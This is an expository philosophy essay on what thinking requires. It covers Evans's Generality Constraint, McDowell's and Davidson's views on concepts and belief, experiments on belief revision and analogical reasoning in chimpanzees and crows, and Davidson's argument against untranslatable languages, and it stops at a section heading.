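# Could a non-human mind be a thinker? Conceptual capacities, mutual intelligibility and the limits of "we"

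## What a thinker is supposed to be able to do

In philosophy of mind, a thinker is a subject that can hold things to be so and whose thoughts are true or false of the world. Adult humans are the uncontroversial case. Philosophers disagree about whether animals without language are thinkers. They have also argued about a speaker nobody could translate, a being with a different logic, an intellect as far above humans as adults are above young children, and, more recently, computer programs that hold conversations. Any verdict on these cases depends on an account of what thinking requires. Much of the discussion goes back to Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) and John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994).

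A thermostat makes a useful contrast. When the room warms up, a metal strip bends, a contact opens and the heating goes off. A person in the same room can think that the room is hot. Sensitivity is not what separates them, since the thermostat may well be the more accurate of the two. But the person can also suppose that the room is hot when it is not, wonder whether the kitchen is hotter, remember that the room was hot yesterday, and drop the thought on learning that she has a fever. Her thought has parts that she can use again elsewhere, other things she believes count for or against it, and the temperature of the room settles whether she is right. The bending of the strip has none of these features. (If the thermostat switches at the wrong temperature, it is wrong only by the standard of whoever installed it.)

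Philosophers have terms for what the person has and the thermostat lacks. A concept is a reusable component of thoughts, such as "hot", "red" or "prime", which a thinker can combine with others to form new thoughts. A conceptual capacity is an ability to think with a concept. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used the phrase "the space of reasons" for the network of relations in which one thing justifies, supports or counts against another. For example, the person's fever is a reason to doubt that the room is hot. A thought has "objective purport" when it is about how things really are, so that whether it is true depends on the world.

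### Thoughts with parts

Evans turned the reusability of concepts into a requirement, which he called the Generality Constraint. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, if someone can think, in the full sense, that Ada is tired and that Ben is hungry, she can also think that Ada is hungry and that Ben is tired, whether or not she has any reason to believe either.

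| | is tired | is hungry |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | Ada is tired | Ada is hungry |
| **Ben** | Ben is tired | Ben is hungry |

Evans described each thought as lying where two series cross. The thoughts about Ada run along a row, the thoughts of someone's being tired run down a column, and "Ada is tired" belongs to both. A grid of twenty names and thirty predicates contains six hundred thoughts but requires only fifty abilities. He reasoned that thinking that Ada is tired uses two abilities together, one for thinking of Ada and one for thinking of something as tired, and that each can be used in other thoughts. Suppose a creature could get into a state that we were inclined to describe as "Ada is tired", but could think nothing else about Ada and could not think of anyone else as tired. That state would be a single undivided response, like the bend in the strip, and we would have no grounds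 for finding two components in it.

How strict the requirement is depends on details that Evans left open, which Clapp and Duhau (2011) set out in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*. Evans exempted grammatical combinations in which the predicate is of the wrong category for the subject, so someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that human thought only roughly meets. Clapp and Duhau add that one has to say what counts as being able to think something, what counts as entertaining it (grasping what would make it true, or merely seeing that it is the sort of thing that could be true), and how many of the recombinations a thinker must manage. Strict answers to all three questions make it doubtful that ordinary humans qualify, while lenient answers to all three make the constraint trivial.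 *The generality of particular thought* takes a position between these extremes, objecting to two arguments for a strong version and offering a new argument for a weaker one.

Evans used the constraint to restrict theories of human thought, but later philosophers, including Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp, use it as a test that a creature must pass to have conceptual thought at all. The choice of reading therefore matters for non-human candidates. A test that ordinary humans might fail is a poor basis for excluding other creatures, so only the weaker readings are of much use here.

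Passing the test is not enough, since a card index can pair every name with every heading, and nobody credits it with thoughts. It lacks initiative, among other things. On Clapp and Duhau's reading, Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, requires that a creature be able to think a thought independently of any particular stimulus. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, likewise stresses using concepts to work out what to do, or what is the case, when no incoming stimulus prompts it. The thermostat never does this, but even if a creature combined its representations unprompted, we would still not know what makes any of them about Ada rather than about nothing, which is the problem McDowell takes up.

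### Why an impact is not a reason

*Mind and World* is a hard book, but two other texts make its argument easier to follow. Pietroski's (1996) critical notice reconstructs the argument step by step, and *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000) contains a lecture McDowell gave in Münster in 1999 and his replies to his critics there.

McDowell asks how our beliefs can be about the world at all. The sceptic takes this for granted and asks whether those beliefs amount to knowledge, but a belief must have content before anyone can ask whether it is justified. McDowell thinks the puzzle comes from two ideas that each seem right. The first is that thinking about the world must be answerable to what the world does to our senses, because otherwise nothing in the world would make it correct or incorrect. The second is that the world's effects on our senses are natural events, such as light striking a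 retina, and that such events cause things without justifying anything. Together, these ideas imply that nobody has ever had a thought about the world, which is absurd, so at least one of them must be revised or rejected.

One way out is to insist that a bare sensory impact can justify a belief, a view Sellars called the Myth of the Given. In Pietroski's example, Sherlock Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim because the skin bears certain marks and snake bites leave such marks. If asked why he believes the marks are there, Holmes would, on this view, eventually stop citing beliefs and point to raw sensation that no concept has shaped. McDowell compares the raw sensation to a dent in a wax tablet. A theorist who examined the dent might work out what had made it, and the fact that the dent has this shape would then be a reason for the theorist to believe something, but the dent itself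 is not a reason for anything. McDowell thinks a brute impact on the senses could at most excuse a belief, as a shove excuses a person for treading on someone's foot without giving him a reason to do it.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson took the opposite position, that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. On his view, experience causes beliefs, but they are justified by how well they fit with our other beliefs. McDowell objects that this leaves thinking constrained only by its own consistency, so that the world causes our beliefs without ever counting for or against them. Pietroski was not persuaded, because Davidson has a worked-out theory of interpretation on which anyone who has beliefs has mostly true ones, and truth is already a relation between beliefs and the world. If one accepts that theory, it is hard to see what problem remains.

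This seems a fair objection. In the Münster lecture, McDowell replies only that Davidson drops the demand that thought answer to experience and never explains why the demand appeals to people. That may be a reason to prefer McDowell's account, but it does not show that Davidson is wrong. Evans proposed that experiences justify beliefs even though their content is not conceptual, which McDowell regards as another form of the Given. Pietroski judged that *Mind and World* had weakened these rival views without demolishing them. The field has not converged since. Watkins observes that Sellars, Davidson, McDowell and Robert Brandom all avoid the Myth but disagree fundamentally about what part sensory intake should play instead.

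McDowell proposes that experience already draws on conceptual capacities. To judge that there is a red cube in front of you, you use your capacities to think of things as red and as cubes, joined in a certain way. When you see that there is a red cube in front of you, the same capacities operate, joined in the same way, but the cube, rather than you, sets them going. He says that judgement exercises the capacities, while perception merely actualises them. The Müller-Lyer illusion shows that perception and judgement can disagree. A person who has measured the lines judges them equal, but they still look unequal to her. What she sees contradicts what she judges, which is possible only if both have content that can be true or false. Having such content also allows an experience to support a belief when nothing has gone wrong.

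McDowell thinks perception can be criticized even though it is involuntary. He imagines a man in Salem who used to see certain women as witches and now reproaches himself for it. The man could not help how the women looked to him, but he can still think he should not have had the concept of a witch.

The last step is a claim about truth. McDowell writes: "When one thinks truly, what one thinks is what is the case." If someone thinks that spring has begun, and it has, then what she thinks is itself a fact. Thoughts can be false, but thought as such is not cut off from the world. The world can therefore constrain what a person thinks when she perceives that things are a certain way, without acting from outside what can be thought. McDowell calls the identity a truism. He also relies on a more contentious claim, that everything that is the case could be truly thought, though he admitted to Willaschek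 that his account of perception does not need it. It would be enough if some of the world could be thought.

### An upbringing and a life

If conceptual capacities belong to the space of reasons, and natural science has no place for that space, they begin to look supernatural. McDowell's answer is second nature, an idea he takes from Aristotle. Human beings are born able to learn a language, and in learning one they acquire an inherited understanding of what is a reason for what. An adult who sees that the fever undermines her belief about the room is doing something as natural to her as walking. McDowell compares becoming responsive to reasons with developing secondary sexual characteristics, since both are part of normal human maturation and neither is supernatural.

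In his Münster replies, McDowell defines second nature as a way of being that a creature acquires through something like training. He accepts that a dog that has learned to roll over on command has a second nature, but denies that this puts the dog in the space of reasons. So the notion explains how responsiveness to reasons could be natural, but not what responsiveness to reasons is, and McDowell declines to give a detailed account of how upbringing produces it.

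Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, found that McDowell's account has an awkward consequence for some human beings. The account applies easily only to individuals who make some reasonable judgements, so people who reach biological maturity without ever mastering a language appear not to have human experience in McDowell's sense. Although McDowell emphasises communal life, Tumulty argues that sharing in it is not enough to include these people, because the social life that counts for McDowell is initiation into reasons. Anyone who finds this result unacceptable has a motive for loosening the criterion that has nothing to do with animals or machines.

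McDowell also ties these capacities to living things. In a passage quoted in Haddock's *McDowell and Idealism*, he says that the idea of a continuous series of exercises of conceptual capacities is just the idea of "a singled out tract of a life". Like the idea of a series of digestive events, he says, it cannot stand alone, without a living thing whose life it is. Haddock takes this to mean that every thinker must be alive, embodied and finite, and argues that this condition is hard to reconcile with McDowell's claim that whatever is the case is thinkable. On a weaker reading, we get the idea of a train of thought from living things but may then apply it more widely. Haddock rejects this reading because McDowell speaks of a single idea, not two separable ones.

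This looks right as a reading of the text, but the passage is weaker as an argument about thinkers. Digestion is by definition something an organism does, and someone who doubted the condition would question whether thinking is like digestion in that respect. Something has to make a series of thoughts the thoughts of a single subject. In humans a continuous life does this, but showing that nothing else could would take a further argument. The condition is also independent of what McDowell says about second nature. Upbringing explains how a subject acquires its capacities, but a living creature might conceivably acquire them some other way, and a thing that was not alive might conceivably go through something like training.

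### Two uses of "conceptual"

McDowell uses "conceptual" strictly, for capacities of freedom. The model case of their use is a judgement in which someone makes up her mind in the light of reasons and can answer for the result. He is defining what he means to talk about, not reporting a discovery about a subject everyone has already identified. He told his Münster critics that for some purposes it might be good to extend the term, even to the discriminations that steer simple organisms. Camp's loose use is narrower than that extension, covering representations that a creature can recombine systematically and of its own accord, whether or not the creature can give or weigh reasons.

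Some disputes depend largely on which use of "concept" the parties have in mind. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, examined McDowell's long arguments with Brandom and with Hubert Dreyfus. Brandom defines concepts narrowly to distinguish rationality from everything else animals and machines can do. McDowell wants concepts to play a role in perception and skilled action. Dreyfus asks how rational understanding grows out of lesser abilities that humans share with infants and other animals. Temple argues that these aims look irreconcilable because all three assume that having concepts requires the rational use of language. Without that assumption, he argues, one can give a graded account in which representation comes first, then concepts in roughly Camp's sense, then the ability to think about one's own thinking.

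The disagreement may be more than verbal. If two people who differ over whether an ape has concepts agree on everything the ape can do, they should stop arguing about the word. But they may still differ over whether recombining representations can amount to holding that something is so. A defender of the strict use will say that holding that the room is hot means taking a stand that evidence could overturn, and that a creature for which nothing counts as evidence has taken no stand. Her opponent will answer that the creature's representations need only change in the right way when the evidence changes, and that seeing evidence *as* evidence is a later refinement. Temple concedes part of the strict case. He finds that Camp's notion cannot by itself explain what is distinctive about human rationality, and he supplements it with John Haugeland's theory of objectivity.

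### Logic, intelligibility and likeness to us

Philosophers know human thinkers best, so when they say what thinking requires, they risk mistaking a human peculiarity for a requirement. There are three plausible places to look for a real limit on what can be a thinker.

The most minimal requirement on a thinker is logical. In a space of reasons, some thoughts have to exclude others. If accepting that the room is hot did nothing to rule out its not being hot, no thermometer reading could count against the belief, and it is unclear what holding it would involve. So a thinker apparently has to respect some logical relations. This leaves open how many, and whether they have to be the ones humans respect.

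Intelligibility to others is a more demanding requirement. Willaschek asked McDowell whose thought is supposed to be able to take in the world. McDowell settled for "ours" and accepted that the word is vague. He ruled out thought in our present concepts, since we must always be ready to revise them, and thought of which humans are biologically capable. He said that any grasp we have of the idea of a thinker centres on ourselves and the people we can talk to, and extends as far as mutual intelligibility does. Two thinkers are mutually intelligible if they could at least in principle come to understand each other. McDowell credits this idea to Davidson and, more tentatively, to Wittgenstein.

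The strictest limit would require a thinker to be like us, with a similar body, senses and upbringing, and a shared feeling for what is relevant. McDowell himself relaxes part of this by allowing that there could be subjects with senses unlike ours who detect qualities we cannot. He says that we would recognise them as subjects only by recognising them as "more of us". His "we" therefore extends beyond the human species, though he does not say how far, and he and the philosopher Jonathan Lear give different accounts of it. On Haddock's reading, being alive is still a requirement.

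Each of these could be a limit on which thinkers we could recognise or a limit on which thinkers there could be, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. McDowell's remarks about intelligibility concern recognition, and what anyone can grasp of the idea of a thinker. He does not say outright that a thinker nobody here could understand is impossible. In other areas, it would plainly be a mistake to infer a limit on what there could be from a limit on what we could recognise. For example, a number may be prime even if it is too large for anyone ever to check, because being prime does not depend on being checked.

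McDowell has a reason for treating thinkers differently. We can define "prime" without mentioning ourselves, but on his view we have no such independent understanding of "thinker", because the idea of a fact and the idea of a thought make sense only together, and we get the idea of a thought from ourselves and from those we can understand. If he is right, someone who believes in unrecognisable thinkers needs to explain what makes them thinkers without tacitly relying on our being able to interpret them. Someone who denies that there could be any needs to show that no such explanation is possible, not just that nobody has found one yet.

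## Animals without language

In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs toward an oak, then swerves and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and it is hard to explain the barking otherwise.

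Malcolm accepted that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, but held that it does not "have the thought", an expression he reserved for creatures with language. Davidson took up the example in "Rational Animals" (1982) and asked exactly what the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat is up the oak and deny that it is up the oldest tree, so these are different beliefs. Nothing the dog does seems to favour one over the other. It is not even clear that the dog can think of the oak as a tree, if that involves knowing that trees grow, need water and have leaves.

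All this makes the dog's belief hard to state in English, but it may still be a belief. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, finds a gap in Davidson's argument that believers need language. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, his conclusion follows only if nothing else has them, and he never argued for that. It is also not obvious that human beliefs are always so definite. The dog's other behaviour would also help narrow down what it believes. If it barks up trunks that a cat can climb and never up lamp posts, we have some reason to say that it sorts things by whether cats can climb them, which is roughly similar to our concept of a tree.

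### Davidson's four premises

Davidson knew that the trouble with the oak did not settle the matter. His main argument, spread over "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals", goes roughly like this:

1. Beliefs come in networks, so a creature with one belief must have many.
2. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp the difference between being right and being wrong about how things are.
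4. A creature can get that grasp only by communicating in language.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs. Davidson thought that wanting, hoping and fearing all depend on having beliefs, so the dog cannot do those either. He did not think animals stupid, and he agreed that we often have no better way to explain what they do than to talk of their beliefs and desires. But the usefulness of such an explanation does not prove that they have beliefs. Someone who knew no engineering might have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's path than to say that it wanted to destroy the aeroplane.

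The conclusion follows from the other three premises without the first. The first premise motivates the worry about whether the dog can think of anything as a tree, but someone who holds that the dog thinks can accept it. The dog presumably has a network of its own, in which the oak is a thing that cats go up, that dogs cannot go up, and that smells of other dogs. This network is small and overlaps little with ours, so "tree" is at best a loose translation of anything in it.

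Few people dispute the third premise, which is close to a definition. Critics mostly reject the second, because having a belief seems to be separate from having the concept of belief, much as being ill is separate from having the concept of illness. In *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, Pompe-Alama (2015) grants that a person may need the concept of belief to recognise that she believes something, but doubts that she needs it to have the belief.

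Davidson defends the second premise with an argument about surprise. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket empties the pocket and finds none. A loud noise might startle a creature with no beliefs, but Davidson held that the man can be surprised only if he notices a contrast between what he believed a moment ago and what he believes now. Noticing this contrast means having a belief about a belief. Davidson held that anyone who has a belief, or at least a belief like this one, could be surprised, and he concluded that anyone with beliefs has the concept of belief.

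The weak step is the claim that every believer could be surprised in this sense. A state that no experience could change would hardly count as a belief, but a creature could lose its belief about the coin and acquire a new one without registering that it had changed its mind. Davidson himself insisted that replacing one belief with another is not enough for surprise. He therefore needs a reason to deny that a creature capable only of such replacement has beliefs, and the coin example does not provide one.

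### Three ways to have the concept of belief

Roskies thinks Davidson's argument looks convincing because "concept of belief" can change meaning between premises. On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept only if it can pass the false-belief test. In the usual version, a child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave, then sees someone else move it. The tester asks where the character will look for it on returning. Most children under about four name its new location. Yet children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be perverse to deny that they have beliefs. So if the test measures the concept of belief, the second premise is false.

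Some psychologists think the usual test is too hard for reasons that have little to do with understanding belief. Onishi and Baillargeon reported in 2005 that fifteen-month-old infants look longer when an actor reaches for a toy somewhere other than where she should believe it is. Other laboratories have had mixed success reproducing such results, but Roskies's criticism does not depend on them. If the infants do understand false belief, they understand it before they have much language, and the fourth premise is false instead. Chimpanzees look in advance at the place where someone falsely believes an object to be, according to the review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, and much the same would follow from this.

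A Davidsonian could say that two-year-olds are still on their way to having beliefs. Davidson later admitted that we lack a good vocabulary for the stages between having no thoughts and having them. But if there are such stages, he has not ruled out that the dog is at one of them.

Davidson's remarks about surprise better fit a much weaker reading, on which having the concept of belief is just grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be. Roskies argues that infants and monkeys can grasp this. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw one toy go behind a screen, then another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. Roskies suggests that the infant need only picture what is behind the screen, compare that picture with what it then sees, and give priority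 to what it sees.

Looking longer at something unexpected doesn't seem enough to show that an animal grasps the difference between appearance and reality. A burglar alarm with a camera stores an image of the empty room, compares each new frame with it and gives priority to the new frame, but nobody would say that the alarm grasps this difference. Longer looking may also mean that the animal is startled, which Davidson distinguished from being surprised.

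*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) provides better evidence. The experimenters let chimpanzees choose between two cups, one of which held food, and varied whether the animals could see where it went. After a chimpanzee chose, they offered to exchange whatever was in its cup for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees took the safe reward more often when they had not seen the food being hidden. The same pattern appeared when they could never see the hiding and the experimenters changed only the number of possible hiding places. When the chimpanzees learned what was in the cup they had not chosen, they adjusted their choice accordingly.

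A chimpanzee that trades its guess about a cup for a certain reward acts as though the guess might be wrong. The Davidsonian can reply that the chimpanzee is only less strongly drawn to that cup and has no thoughts about its guess. But then the grasp of error that the third premise requires must again be much more than sensitivity to the chance of being wrong, and the Davidsonian still has to explain why a believer needs it.

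Roskies also considers an intermediate reading, on which the concept of belief is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Chimpanzees can at least keep track of what others have seen. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues in which a chimpanzee subject and a competitor took turns choosing from three buckets. Both had watched a piece of food go into one bucket, and only the subject had watched another piece go into a second. The third was empty. If the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, the subject tended to avoid the bucket they both knew about, where the food was probably gone. The chimpanzees showed this preference only when the competitor had gone first, so a habit of avoiding any food the competitor had seen would not explain it.

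An animal can track what a rival has seen without attributing a belief to the rival. Roskies concedes that the evidence is least settled here and that attributing beliefs as such may require language, or at least symbols. But Davidson gives no reason why a creature must attribute beliefs to others before it can have its own.

### Why communication?

The fourth premise rests on an analogy with surveying. Davidson observed that a person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance. To find the distance, she would need a second position and a baseline between the two. In his view, the idea of an objective world similarly requires two creatures that respond to the same object and to each other, with language as the baseline between them. When their responses differ, each has a use for the thought that one of them is wrong about the object. He admitted that the analogy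 was not a proof.

Roskies objects that nothing in the triangle requires speech. Two creatures that hunt together or quarrel over a carcass also respond to a common object and to each other. She also objects that I could triangulate with another creature only if I already took it to be part of a world outside me, and then I would already have the notion of objectivity that the triangle was meant to give me. McDowell credits animals with far less than Roskies does, but he makes almost the same complaint in *Mind and World*, that if the two subjects are already in place, it is too late to explain where their concept of objectivity comes from.

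It is also odd that Davidson gives speech this privilege, since he thinks we find out what people believe by making the best overall sense of what they do, and speaking is only part of what they do. Pompe-Alama imagines a neighbour who announces that he is saving for a summer holiday and walks into the casino the next day. We would judge him by the visit to the casino rather than by what he said. She adds that our inability to say how an animal represents things would not show that it represents them differently from us. The fourth premise needs a claim about what there is, not just about what we can recognise.

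### An environment and a world

McDowell reaches a conclusion close to Davidson's without asking whether the dog has the concept of belief. In *Mind and World* he borrows a contrast from Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that animals live in an environment while human beings have a world. An environment, in this sense, is a succession of problems and opportunities. Things in it matter to an animal as food, danger or a way out, and the animal's biological needs at the time determine how it responds. Someone who has a world can take an interest in how things are whether or not they affect her needs, and can ask what she has reason to do about them.

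He thinks animals perceive and feel pain and fear, so he does not regard them as machines. In his account, humans share animals' perceptual sensitivity to features of their surroundings, but in a special form that responsiveness to reasons has shaped throughout. He resists the idea that humans perceive as animals do and then add concepts on top.

In later work McDowell illustrates the difference with an animal that runs from a predator. The danger is a reason to run, and the animal runs because of it, so in one sense the animal responds to a reason. But he thinks it cannot step back from the urge to run and ask whether the danger is a good enough reason. Human beings can do this, even if they usually don't, so in his view only they respond to reasons *as* reasons.

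This avoids the weakest part of Davidson's case, because a creature can respond to reasons as reasons without any general theory of belief. But the description of animal life looks too simple. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees seem to build their night nests in the direction of the tree where they expect to feed the next morning. If so, they plan ahead as well as respond to immediate problems. McDowell could reply that such planning still serves a biological need and involves no weighing of reasons. The contrast would then depend entirely on the ability to step back, which leaves open what stepping back looks like in a creature that cannot talk about it.

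### Simple thoughts, and thoughts put to work

Davidson and McDowell both draw a sharp line between creatures with language and creatures without it. In *Animal Minds*, the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock calls one version of this view lingualism. It holds that animals lack beliefs, desires and intentions because having such states conceptually requires a public language such as English. An inner code in the brain, of the kind some cognitive scientists postulate, would not count as such a language.

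Glock rejects lingualism but holds an intermediate position, which he defended in an earlier paper, "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000). On this view animals can have thoughts, but only simple ones that behaviour without words can express. The dog at the oak shows by pawing and barking that it believes the cat is up there. Wittgenstein remarked that a dog may believe its master is at the door, and asked whether it could also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. Glock's position explains why that question sounds odd, since nothing the dog could do today would show that it believes its master will come the day after tomorrow, and not just that he will come at some time.

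Glock also denies that a believer must possess every concept we use to report its belief. We say "oak" because that is our word for what the dog is barking up. He rejects the view that beliefs are built out of concepts, which would make the report false unless the dog had the concept "oak". This answers Davidson's puzzle about the oldest tree. However, it means that a simple thought may have no parts that the thinker could use again, which makes it unclear how the dog's thought differs from the single undivided response that Evans's Generality Constraint was meant to exclude.

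Camp requires thoughts to have parts that can be recombined, but she does not require language. Human language makes it much easier to recombine representations and to think about absent things, and perhaps no other animal recombines them as freely as humans do. Still, an animal that can work out how to use an absent tool to reach food it cannot see has used its thoughts in the relevant way. Unlike McDowell's ability to step back, this is something experimenters can hope to look for, though it is difficult to find a task that an animal could not solve in some simpler way.

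### Crows and the relation of sameness

Sameness is a good candidate for a concept that goes beyond what the senses provide. A pair of red circles and a pair of blue crosses have no shape or colour in common, but the two members of each pair are alike. To recognise that the pairs are similar in this way, an animal apparently has to compare one relation with another.

In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues tested two hooded crows at Moscow State University. They first taught the birds a simpler task, matching cards by colour, shape or number of items. A crow saw a sample card between two covered cups, each with a card on top, and found mealworms by uncovering the cup whose card matched the sample. The birds then matched cards by size as well, without being trained to.

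In the main experiment, each card showed two items. On relational trials, neither of the two choices shared any items with the sample. For example, if the sample showed two shapes of the same size, the right choice was another pair of equal size but different shape, and if the sample showed shapes of unequal size, the right choice was another unequal pair. The experimenters put food under both cups on these trials, so the crows got a reward whatever they chose and could not learn the rule from the results. An opaque screen kept the bird and the experimenter from seeing each other, which ruled out unintended hints. Each session mixed 12 relational trials with 36 trials on which one choice matched the sample exactly and only the correct cup had food under it.

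The crows succeeded from the start. In their first sessions with size, shape and colour combined, one crow chose correctly on 27 of 36 relational trials and the other on 29, where guessing would give about 18. They did no worse on these trials than on exact-match trials. Over all eight sessions with each property, the two birds averaged about 69 and 75 per cent on relational trials. The lowest score was 61 per cent, by one crow on colour. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues later found the same spontaneous success in two young orange-winged amazon parrots (*Analogical reasoning in amazons*).

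Two birds of each species is a small sample, although each bird scored well above chance. It is harder to tell what the birds were matching. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in 2008 that an animal can pass tests of this type by responding to how varied a display is. A card with two equal shapes looks more uniform than a card with two unequal ones, so a crow could pair uniform cards with each other without any idea of a relation. Smirnova and colleagues themselves say it would be premature to suppose that crows process the pairs as humans do. Within each phase, the crows also matched equal size only with equal size, or like colour only with like colour. Song et al. (2024), in *Stimulus-dependent emergence of understanding the same–different concept in budgerigars*, note that there is still very little evidence of animals transferring sameness from one dimension to another.

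The experiment bears on the assumption that having any concept requires language or at least symbols, which would make the fourth premise easy to defend. There was some evidence for this, such as the chimpanzees Roskies mentions, which learned to match relations only after training with tokens for "same" and "different". The crows had no tokens, but they did have long practice in matching single items. In *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues suggest that the crows' success may depend critically on that practice. Tokens would then be one way of drawing an animal's attention to sameness, not a requirement for it.

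A Davidsonian can accept all these results without granting that the animals have concepts. Davidson denied that telling things apart amounts to having a concept, even when the difference is subtle and took much learning to detect. Otherwise, he remarked, we would have to credit butterflies and olive trees with concepts. He thought a creature with a concept must be able to understand that it has misapplied it. The crows got mealworms on the relational trials whether they were right or wrong, so the rewards gave them no sign of a mistake. Camp's account also doesn't settle whether the crows have concepts. They applied sameness to new materials, which looks systematic, but the cards were always in front of them, so the trials don't show whether they could think about sameness when the cards were absent.

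### Chimpanzees and undermined evidence

An experiment on error would need an animal to discover that its grounds for a choice were bad. Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published a set of such experiments in *Science* in October 2025. They worked at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*

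The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes two experiments with 15 chimpanzees. The experimenters hid food in one of two places and gave the chimpanzee a clue that favoured one of them. After choosing, the chimpanzee received a clue that favoured the other place and could choose again. One clue was strong, such as a sight of the food, and the other weak, such as a rattle from a shaken container. In both experiments, the chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong one did (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, both p < .001).

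This behaviour has a simple explanation. If each clue pulls the chimpanzee towards a place, and sight pulls harder than sound, it will end up at the place with the stronger pull without considering its evidence at all. Another experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, was meant to rule out this explanation. The second piece of information only removed the support for the first place, without favouring the other. Philosophers call such information an undermining defeater.

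In the sound version, the chimpanzee heard something rattle in one container and chose it. The experimenter then took out a stone, which could have made the noise, or in the control condition a leaf, which could not. In the sight version, the chimpanzee chose a place where it had seen food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it, or in the control condition a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched their choice more often after the stone and the picture than after the leaf and the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and the effect did not differ detectably between sound and sight (χ² = 0.11, p = .743).

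The leaf is a good control because it shows that the animals were not just put off by seeing something inedible come out of the container. They seem to have taken the stone to be the cause of the noise, and so no longer treated the noise as a sign of food.

Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness to reasons means that "you're really aware why you hold certain beliefs", and she takes the chimpanzees' change of mind as evidence that they have it. If she is right, the result counts against the fourth premise and against McDowell's claim that animals do not respond to reasons as reasons. A Davidsonian will reply, drawing on Davidson's coin example, that the chimpanzee believed the food was here and now believes it is probably there, but nothing in its behaviour shows that it compares the two beliefs. It may be thinking only about stones and noises. Scientific American's *Chimps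 Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts what the chimpanzees did with the way an amoeba follows chemical signals to food, but an animal could do more than the amoeba by reasoning about causes and still never reason about itself, as Schleihauf's reading requires.

That reply is correct about what the experiment shows, but it gives little reason to deny that the chimpanzee has beliefs. A detective who learns that the gardener left the footprints stops suspecting the lodger. She too is thinking about boots and flower beds, and may give no thought to her own state of mind, yet we would still say that she believed something, had a reason for it, and gave it up when the reason failed. McDowell can add that she *could* ask whether her evidence was any good, and could answer for her verdict if challenged. For him, that further ability makes her thinking conceptual in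 the strict sense. But even if the chimpanzee lacks that ability, it may still have held something to be so.

Other animals may not do as well. *Nonverbal Rationality?* examined dogs, pigs and two-year-old children on a harder task. A human informant indicated where a reward was by crouching, lifting something or making a sound. Some informants were reliable and others indicated the right place only half the time, so the subjects had to work out over many trials whom to trust. All three groups responded unselectively to the unreliability, though to different degrees. It is hard to use this result as evidence that dogs lack beliefs, because two-year-olds, who can talk at least a little, also responded unselectively, and nobody infers from this that they have no beliefs.

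One further experiment comes closer to Davidson's own triangle, since it involves two creatures disagreeing about one object without language. Each of 22 chimpanzees chose a place, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the opposite one. The subject could see whether the competitor had evidence, though not always what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when they had strong evidence and the competitor had none (z = 2.02, p = .043). However, this result is statistically much weaker than the others, and the comparison changes both animals' evidence at once. A chimpanzee with no evidence of its own might switch more readily whatever the competitor knew. To show that it treats the other animal as someone who could be right where it was wrong, an experiment would have to keep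 the subject's evidence fixed and vary only the competitor's.

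## A speaker whose language cannot be translated

Suppose a visitor steps out of a spacecraft and seems to talk. It produces long, varied runs of sound, pauses as though waiting for an answer, and starts again. Linguists record everything but cannot translate it, and nobody ever could. The chimpanzees at Ngamba gave some evidence of thought without speech, whereas the visitor produces what looks like speech but we cannot tell what it means. The visitor might be a speaker whose thoughts we cannot know, or it might only be making noise.

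In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that we cannot make sense of the first possibility. He was arguing against conceptual relativism, the view that people may organise experience with systems of categories so different that the beliefs of one group have no counterparts in another. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought something like this about speakers of Hopi and English, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn about scientists on either side of a scientific revolution. Davidson pointed out that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn described the old science in the language of the new. If we can follow their examples, the differences they describe are too small to support conceptual relativism, which needs a case more like the visitor's, where translation fails.

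Davidson ties conceptual schemes to languages. Speakers of different languages share a scheme if one language can be translated into the other, so the question about alien concepts becomes whether there could be a language that we cannot translate. A quick argument says no, because any evidence that an alien visitor's sounds are untranslatable is equally evidence that they are not speech. Davidson accepted this conclusion but disliked the argument, since it comes close to simply stipulating that a language must be translatable. He wanted to argue for that requirement, and much of what he says depends on his account of how people come to understand one another.

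### Solving for belief and meaning together

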